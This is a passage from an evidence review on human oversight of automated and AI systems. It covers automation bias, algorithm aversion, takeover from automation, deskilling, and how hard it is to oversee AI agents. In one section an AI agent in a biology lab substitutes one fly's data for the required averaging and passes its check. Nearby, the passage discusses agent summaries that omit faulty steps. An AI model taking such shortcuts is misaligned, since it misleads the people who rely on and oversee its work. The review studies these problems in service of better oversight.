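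The group given sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the group given flawed advice about 73%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered cases was about twice as large.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had the baseline needed to show harm. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without it.

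### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School ran the largest recent set of experiments, described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people seven reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

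In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was primed to be right and 31.5% when primed to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

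Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. The 79.8% figure overstates how often that happened. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own with this type of puzzle, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have given that answer anyway. The 14-point drop below the unaided score is a better measure of harm, although it understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot because it includes puzzles that participants answered without consulting it.

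It also isn't clear that the participants were unreasonable. An ordinary chatbot gets most puzzles like these right, and nobody had told them that this one would be wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be the best policy. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the theory is that AI influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

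The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of every answer. Because the group received both the money and the feedback, their effects can't be separated.

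### The same mark from a machine or a colleague

In all of these experiments, people may have followed the advice regardless of who gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of the AI label in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was lenient. The proposal was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an algorithm, with no other difference between the two versions.

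When the proposed grade was harsh, teachers' own grades were 1.39 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 points from it if labeled as an algorithm's. After adjustment for subject, county and teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, the 22% increase that Goulas and colleagues emphasize. They found no reliable difference with lenient proposals, but the uncertainty ranged from a 0.6-point improvement to a 0.4-point worsening.

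The gap under the human label matters at least as much. Leaving the harsh grade alone would have produced a gap of 3 points. When the proposal was labeled as a colleague's, teachers left almost half of that error uncorrected, even though they only had to count the correct answers on a list. The algorithm label added perhaps another tenth of the original error. Most of what looks like deference to AI in this experiment is deference to any proposed grade. Shin cites an earlier study of chest X-rays with a similar result. Physicians given inaccurate advice did roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the label named an AI or a human colleague.

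Goulas and colleagues explain the label's effect mainly by perceived competence, and attribute 73% of it to teachers who thought the harsh algorithm was more able. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings might be justifications for their grades. The effect seemed larger among younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers, although these differences are uncertain.

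In a survey at the end, the same teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. An organisation that only asked them about AI grading would have concluded they were sceptics and missed that they let harsh AI grades stand.

### Algorithm aversion

Experiments have also studied disuse. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, such as forecasts of how well business school applicants would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

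Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues had found aversion to algorithms, but in people who had seen the model err. The findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues mostly tested people who had not seen the algorithm perform. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

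Radiologists showed a similar reluctance in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, though both were based partly on the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

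*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. If the physicians with access had copied its answers, they would have done much better. This looks like disuse, but the physicians wrote their own questions to the model, and some may have received poor answers because they asked badly.

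The radiologists in this experiment gave AI too little weight, while those studied by Dratsch and colleagues made errors by following it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) helps explain how the same person could do both. In its online fact-checking experiment, people responded too weakly to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A person can therefore check something less carefully because an AI is present, then overrule the AI based on that check.

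### When an overseer improves a decision

The harm from trusting an AI system too much (misuse) or too little (disuse) depends on how accurate the system is. Take a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan. Let *a* be the share of decisions that the AI gets right alone. An overseer reviews each decision, reversing a share *h* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overriding a share *f* of the right ones. In signal detection theory, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Misuse lowers *h* and disuse raises *f*.

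A final decision is right either because the AI was right and she left it alone, or because the AI was wrong and she reversed it:

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Subtracting a gives the overseer's contribution, which is (1 − a)h − af. She adds the errors she catches and takes away the correct outputs she spoils. Her contribution is positive only if

h / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It rises steeply as the AI improves, so an overseer has to become much more selective just to avoid doing damage. The table describes an overseer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, so her ratio h/f is 12.

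| AI accuracy alone | Ratio h/f needed | Joint accuracy | Her contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 88% | +8 points |
| 90% | 9 | 91.5% | +1.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | 93.25% | −1.75 points |
| 99% | 99 | 94.65% | −4.35 points |

The reviewer raises overall accuracy when the AI system is less than about 92% accurate. Above that, she lowers overall accuracy, even though she catches most of the system's errors and rarely overrides a correct output.

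In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. Reviewers with that ratio would improve on an AI system only if it was less than about 73% accurate, which is their break-even point. With money and feedback, the ratio was about 5.4 and the break-even point about 84%. Both break-even points are slightly too high, because the puzzles had more than two possible answers and some people replaced one wrong answer with another.

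The same calculation works for the mammograms if h is the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists replaced with the correct rating. The simulated product was deliberately bad and was right in 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. With its help, inexperienced radiologists would score about 62%, moderately experienced ones about 64% and very experienced ones about 71%, so only the very experienced group would match the product alone.

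As with rare errors, though, accuracy is the wrong goal when a missed error does more harm than a wrong override. At an AI accuracy of 95%, the overseer in the table catches 30 of the 50 wrong outputs in every 1,000 and wrongly overrides about 48 correct ones. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the ratio she needs at 95% falls from 19 to 1.9. An organisation that wants to justify oversight of an accurate system therefore has to say which errors it wants to prevent and how much worse they are than wrong overrides.

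An overseer can also contribute more by choosing which outputs to review. Suppose the same 95% accurate system is only 70% accurate on a tenth of its outputs, and it marks those outputs as uncertain. If she reviews only the marked outputs and accepts the rest, joint accuracy is about 96.5%, compared with 93.25% if she reviews everything. Her skill is the same either way, so the whole gain comes from matching her reliance to the system's reliability in each case. The gain depends on the system marking the right outputs, which a confidently wrong language model would not do.

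### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 results. On average, combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The latter difference was small (standardised difference −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A hospital that must have a doctor in charge would therefore usually gain from adding an AI system, but one with a very good AI system might lose by adding a doctor.

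Although the average doesn't show it, the combination tended to beat both the people and the AI system when the people were the better of the two. When the system was better, the combination tended to do worse than the system alone. The formula would predict this pattern. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Presumably, people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who are close to guessing can't, and mostly do harm when they override it.

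Losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while results were more promising in tasks where they created something. Overseeing AI mainly involves making decisions. However, the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most people had used a language model at work. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) also objects that participants had too little opportunity to learn, and so could not adapt how they worked with the AI. An overseer with a year's experience of one tool might do better than a participant who first used it an hour ago, if someone tells her which of her decisions were wrong.

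A more recent comparison, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. Teams assessed whether published social science could be reproduced, and those assisted by AI did better than those led by AI, but no better than those working without it.

### Do better systems invite harmful over-reliance?

According to clause 9.11.4 of the technical report, on cognitive science research, highly reliable systems lead to over-reliance and so to misuse, as in aviation, while unreliable ones lead to mistrust and so to disuse, as with electronic health records. The clause applies the same reasoning to robustness, resilience and accuracy, and warns that "better systems inspire trust, which can cause systemic failure" in situations a system is not built to handle. It recommends a "nuanced view" of optimising such measures.

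People respond to the reliability they see. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who were paid for accuracy and learned immediately when the chatbot had misled them rejected far more of its wrong answers. The mammogram experiment opened with ten correct suggestions to build credibility, but without a comparison group, nobody knows how much they contributed.

Perceived reliability can be far from actual reliability, and in several experiments people's reliance on a system did not match how reliable it was. Without feedback, people followed four-fifths of the wrong answers from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, which is misuse of an unreliable system. People who had seen a statistical model outperform a human declined to bet on the model, which is disuse of the better forecaster. In a 1993 cockpit experiment, participants monitored automation poorly when its reliability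 stayed constant, even though the constant level was low for some of them. Reputation, fluency and a steady record all seem to affect reliance alongside accuracy. None of these experiments directly tested the effect of greater reliability by comparing people who had used a good system for months with people who had used a better one.

For over-reliance to do overall harm, it must also lose more accuracy than the better system gains. The overseer in the table reaches 88% accuracy with an AI system that is 80% accurate. Suppose an update raises the system to 85% and she is so impressed that she stops checking. Accuracy then falls from 88% to 85%, even though the system has improved. If the update had raised the system to 95%, accuracy would have risen to 95% without any checking. For average accuracy, then, the clause holds when a small improvement causes a large drop in checking, but not when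 the improvement is large.

Its warning about situations that a system isn't built for is stronger, because average accuracy can hide errors in those situations. Suppose 20 patients in every 1,000 have a condition that the system rarely met in training, and it gets half of those cases wrong. An overseer who catches 60% of errors would stop 6 of the 10 mistakes. If she stops checking because the system does well on the other 980 patients, all 10 mistakes get through, all affecting the same small group. Overall accuracy would change by about half a percentage point, which a hospital could easily overlook.

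This is a reason to measure h and f separately for unusual cases, since an overseer who does well on ordinary cases may have stopped checking the few for which she is needed. Limiting the system's accuracy to keep her alert would leave the other 980 patients worse off.

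## Taking over when the system fails

Taking over from an autopilot or a car's driving system is harder than replacing a faulty draft note. A doctor who finds a serious error in a draft note can delete the draft and write the note herself, and because the patient has already gone home, nothing gets worse while she types. A pilot or driver has to take over while the aircraft or car is still moving, usually just when something has gone wrong.

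To take over from a failing system, an operator has to notice the failure, understand the state of the task, choose an action and carry it out. For example, an operator might be supervising a chemical reactor while software keeps it at a set temperature. A cooling valve sticks and the reactor starts to heat up. She has to notice the rise, work out that the cause is a valve and not a faulty thermometer, decide whether to cut the feed or open a second cooling line, and adjust whichever she chooses by the right amount. Automation can make each of these steps harder.

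### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues, mostly with examples from process plants, that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to include emergencies. By "irony" Bainbridge meant a result directly opposite to what people might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, read her as describing solutions that make a problem worse, and they apply the idea to the remedies that human factors engineers favour, including training and procedures.

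Operators become worse at noticing faults because nobody can watch a display where little happens attentively for long, as Mackworth's clock test had shown. Bainbridge concluded that alarms must alert them instead, but this raises the question of who will notice when an alarm stops working. Control software can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one cooling valve sticks, the software may open another, and the temperature stays normal until the second valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

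Operators need time to understand what a process is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. They built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions, which is more useful than a list of readings. The reactor's supervisor has no such preparation when an alarm goes off, so she has to act on very little information or lose time catching up.

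To choose an action, an operator who takes over needs to know how the process behaves under unusual conditions. People remember this knowledge when they use it often, and they develop it mainly by trying things and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Written procedures can't cover every fault, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on the operators to supply the intelligence.

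Carrying out the action is partly a physical skill. An experienced operator can move the process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become a beginner again after years of only monitoring. She may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her last correction. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so she needs more skill than on a normal day.

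The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge argued this with support from a few earlier studies, and only later experiments measured how much skill operators lose.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who published it in 1995. She calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. The reactor's supervisor reaches the first level if she sees that the temperature is 190 degrees, the second if she realises the cooling is failing, and the third if she expects the reactor to pass its safe limit in four minutes.

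People can perceive something correctly and still misunderstand it. SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet a minute when they intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a normal approach speed, that would be about four times the intended rate. If this account is right, the pilots knew what number they had entered but mistook a descent rate for an angle.

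In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people choose routes in a simulated navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The program's share of the decision ranged from none to all. When the program failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide by themselves. They had also understood the situation less well, although they had perceived the basic information about as accurately as the others. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because these people had been receiving information passively. The sessions were far too short for anyone's skills to have faded, so even a competent operator can struggle to take over.

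Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Dekker and Hollnagel, among other sceptics, argue in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as "loss of situation awareness" can become circular explanations. For example, an investigator might infer from a pilot's error that he had lost awareness, then say that the loss caused the error. Experimenters can avoid this circularity by pausing a simulation before anything goes wrong and asking people what is happening, but accident investigators usually have no such measurement.

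### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the outcome. A correlation of +1 would mean that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that it fell each time.

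| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance and worse recovery. The figure for situation awareness is weaker evidence than it appears, because Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors as signs of lost awareness, which reintroduces the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized. Results also varied between experiments. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, awareness tended to rise with more automation.

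The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people engaged enough to take over later. This is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others did not measure recovery.

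None of this establishes that less automation is safer. Suppose the automation fails in a share *q* of cases. A further step of automation brings a gain *G* whenever the system works and an extra loss *L* whenever it fails. On average, the step is worth taking if

(1 − q)G > qL

If the system fails in one case out of a thousand, the loss in that case would have to be 999 times the gain in each of the others to cancel the benefit. That could happen in an aircraft, where the gain is a slightly smoother flight and the loss is a crash, but probably not in an office. A rank correlation measures how consistently the gain and the loss occur, not their size. Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts.

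### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured takeover time most often in driving, usually as the time from a warning to the driver's first braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average was a little under 3 seconds, but averages for different test conditions ranged from less than a second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet. They also responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so a driver facing her first failure on a real road may take longer than these averages.

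In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) deliberately removed time pressure by asking 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest.

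Some drivers took as long as 25.7 seconds to resume control when they could choose their own pace, though they might have been quicker in an emergency. A designer who allows only the average response time would leave roughly half of all drivers with too little time, and the slowest with far too little.

A driver may touch the brake without understanding what she is braking for. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that simulator studies have found that drivers respond later, drive worse manually and swerve more aggressively after a period of automation. These effects seemed to be more severe after longer periods, but it is uncertain how far the results apply to real roads.

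### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The operator of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking away from the road, but even a driver who watches the road may be unable to step in. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments, in work associated with Volvo Cars. The drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a bag, and their own car did not avoid it.

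Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation under supervised automation, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. A camera that monitors the driver's eyes would have classified them as attentive. The researchers had explained the system's limits and told the drivers that they were responsible for supervising it, but neither this nor reminders to pay attention prevented the crashes. Some of the drivers even had their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers didn't understand that they had to act. They seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, as it had dealt with everything else.

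The test track may have encouraged that expectation, because few people think that researchers will let them crash. Half an hour of faultless driving is also a short time to form a habit. Owners who use such a system every day might trust it more, or might have learned from its mistakes. But the drivers evidently could have avoided the obstacle. In related tests, when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same event, nobody crashed. The request removed any doubt about who had to act, but a system can only issue one if it detects that it is about to fail.

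### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Manufacturers have to make assumptions about how operators will respond to a fault, because its danger depends partly on whether somebody will correct it. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both aircraft, a faulty sensor had caused a software function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS worked only during manual flight, so the pilots already had control in the ordinary sense, but they had to notice that software was counteracting their inputs and stop it.

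Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, correct it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure for switching off the motor responsible. It had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the NTSB found that those tests reproduced only the nose-down movement, not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts about unreliable speed and altitude readings. The crews had to work out which of these problems was real and which to deal with first, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a fault could produce when they predict how pilots will respond.

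Some people in aviation blamed the crews' training or skill instead. They could cite the first aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew met the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely, though a third pilot in the cockpit may have helped. Recovery was therefore possible, but a safety assessment requires an estimate of how often ordinary crews would recover, and Boeing's tests could not have provided one. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crews of the first aircraft had no description of the function they were trying to counteract.

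### Skills that fade

In the examples so far, the operators mostly had the necessary skills but lacked awareness or information. Bainbridge also worried that the skills would decline. Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and graded their flying.

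The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of their position or did not know which navigational step came next, and some failed to recognise a broken instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

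Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, and this evidence supports her mainly on the mental ones. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in his career, so the weak navigators may never have been good at it. Mind-wandering might also be a sign of a less engaged pilot rather than a cause of poor performance. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions that aviation encourages pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. The result raises doubts about this common remedy, because a pilot who flies by hand while a computer still shows her where she is and where to go next is practising the manual skills that seemed to last anyway.

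In medicine, the best-known evidence of fading skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the colonoscopy video, and doctors used it for some patients but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. For each period, they measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

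That share fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

Other things could explain why the doctors found fewer adenomas without AI in the later period. Nobody had randomly assigned patients to an examination with or without AI, so the patients examined without it in that period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with AI, which was almost three-quarters more than before, and hurried doctors find less. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but lost the habit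 of searching hard, because they had grown used to a tool that pointed things out. The difference would matter to a hospital, because a habit could return within days of removing the tool, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Testing the same doctors again after some months without AI would help to show which they had lost.

### Skills that people never learn

A person who learns a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that an older colleague is losing. Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They had to complete tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

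The AI group scored 50% on average, while the group that worked alone scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code does not work). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers who worked alone ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which is probably how they learned more.

The average covers people who used the assistant in very different ways. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored much better than those who had it write everything. But people chose how to use it, so the engineers who scored better may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it does not show what either group would have remembered a month later, or whether the AI group would have caught up after using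 the library more.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned different tools to nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, so the students did not choose whether to use AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on math practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Students with a second version, which gave teacher-designed hints without giving away answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI. The effect on learning therefore depended on how the tool worked.

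In both trials, people could complete a task with AI and then did worse without it. Neither trial can show that skills decay, because nobody had the skill at the beginning. Whether people lost a skill or never learned it matters for takeovers, because an expert whose skill has faded can practise and often remembers what good work looks like, while somebody who never learned may not realise that anything is missing.

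Bainbridge observed that the automated process plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and she warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The Straits Times describes a similar arrangement in software, where Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The senior engineers learned by writing and fixing code themselves. If their juniors mostly prompt an AI and wait for approval, it isn't clear who will be qualified to approve changes in fifteen years.

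### Taking over from an AI agent

Someone who takes over from an AI agent often can't see the state of the task the way a driver who looks up from her phone can see the road. That state depends on dozens of steps the agent took, some of them based on assumptions it never mentioned.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of Magentic-One, a system of five agents that work together. Researchers asked it which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. A person could look up the answer, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach theirs, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it at an ordinary speed would take about half an hour, which is about as long as Bainbridge's plant operators spent preparing for a shift. Someone who read the log might still not learn why the agents chose a tool or changed their approach.

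Checking the result instead of the steps saves time but can miss the failure. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. One agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

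If that agent had stopped halfway, a scientist who took over would have continued from a table that looked complete but repeated one fly's data. Another error in the same laboratory arose because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame, yet the code runs and the graph looks reasonable. These failures resemble the hidden faults that Bainbridge warned about, because nothing visible goes wrong until somebody relies on the result.

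Passi and Singh also point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. But most agents can stop without crashing, so the person can take an hour to understand the situation, whereas a driver has only a few seconds. Stopping does not always leave things in a safe state, though. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, some records may be duplicated and others missing. Staff may be unable to use either database until someone works out which changes the agent completed.

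An agent's own summary may leave out the step that went wrong, which makes it a risky shortcut for someone taking over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits save time when the agent follows its plan, but during a takeover they could lead a developer to repair the system the plan describes instead of the one that exists.

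### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument. They argue that current ways of building and using agents harm oversight, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one routine request after another get tired and learn to stop reading the requests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to recognise a bad step even when they do read it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give overseers' cognitive needs the same priority as an agent's capabilities, and employers to protect people's skills, for example by having them regularly do the work without AI.

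Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will reward agents for sounding that way and make the next round of oversight harder. Each step is plausible, and the overseers' uncritical approval resembles the results on automation bias, but the paper presents the complete loop as a risk, not as something anyone has observed.

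The evidence that skills fade is mixed. The pilots in Casner's study kept their manual skills, and the Polish doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study used AI to do a task, which is different from spending months overseeing an agent. A convincing test would follow people for a year or more while they oversee agents, and compare their unaided work with that of similar people who don't oversee agents.

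Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but people need attention and expertise to use them, and they are losing both. They say the hope that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

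Another reply is that people can safely give up some skills. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, for example, and they don't need to. Practising an obsolete skill takes time away from useful ones, so an employer who made everyone work without AI once a week would need a reason to preserve each skill they practised. The US Naval Academy applied this reasoning to celestial navigation and stopped teaching it in the late 1990s, because satellite positioning was much more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because the Navy would need a backup if an enemy disabled the satellites.

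Bainbridge's paper gives a way to tell which skills matter for takeovers. If a process can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically, and nobody needs to practise rescuing it. If a failure develops within a few seconds, practice won't help, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If it can't be, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant. Takeover skills matter when stopping is dangerous or expensive and a person has time to make a difference, as with an aircraft with broken instruments or a half-moved database. In these cases the skill is part of the safety system, and anyone who gives it up has to replace it with something else.

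An overseer who never takes over still needs some skills to judge whether the system is right. It probably does little harm if the doctor becomes slower at writing notes, but she has to remember which omissions are dangerous. In programming, forgetting the exact wording of a command may be harmless, but the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind on debugging, which is a large part of checking an AI's code.

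Doctors can safely lose the ability to find adenomas without AI during colonoscopy only if the tool is always switched on and they find at least as many with it as they used to find alone. In the Polish centres, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, compared with 28.4% before the tool arrived. The patients were different and the doctors were busier, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the tool made things worse, but it gives no evidence that the old skill has become unnecessary.

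## Workload, pace and the working environment

An overseer who has kept all her skills will still miss errors if outputs reach her faster than she can read them, or if so little happens that her attention wanders. Both are problems of mental workload, which is how much mental effort a task requires.

### Measuring mental workload

The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, notes that mental workload "has resisted precise definition". Some researchers use the term to mean the demands of the task, while others mean the effort a person makes or how well she performs. These can change in opposite directions. If a tool gives a doctor twice as many drafts to review and she starts skimming them, the demand has risen but her effort may have fallen.

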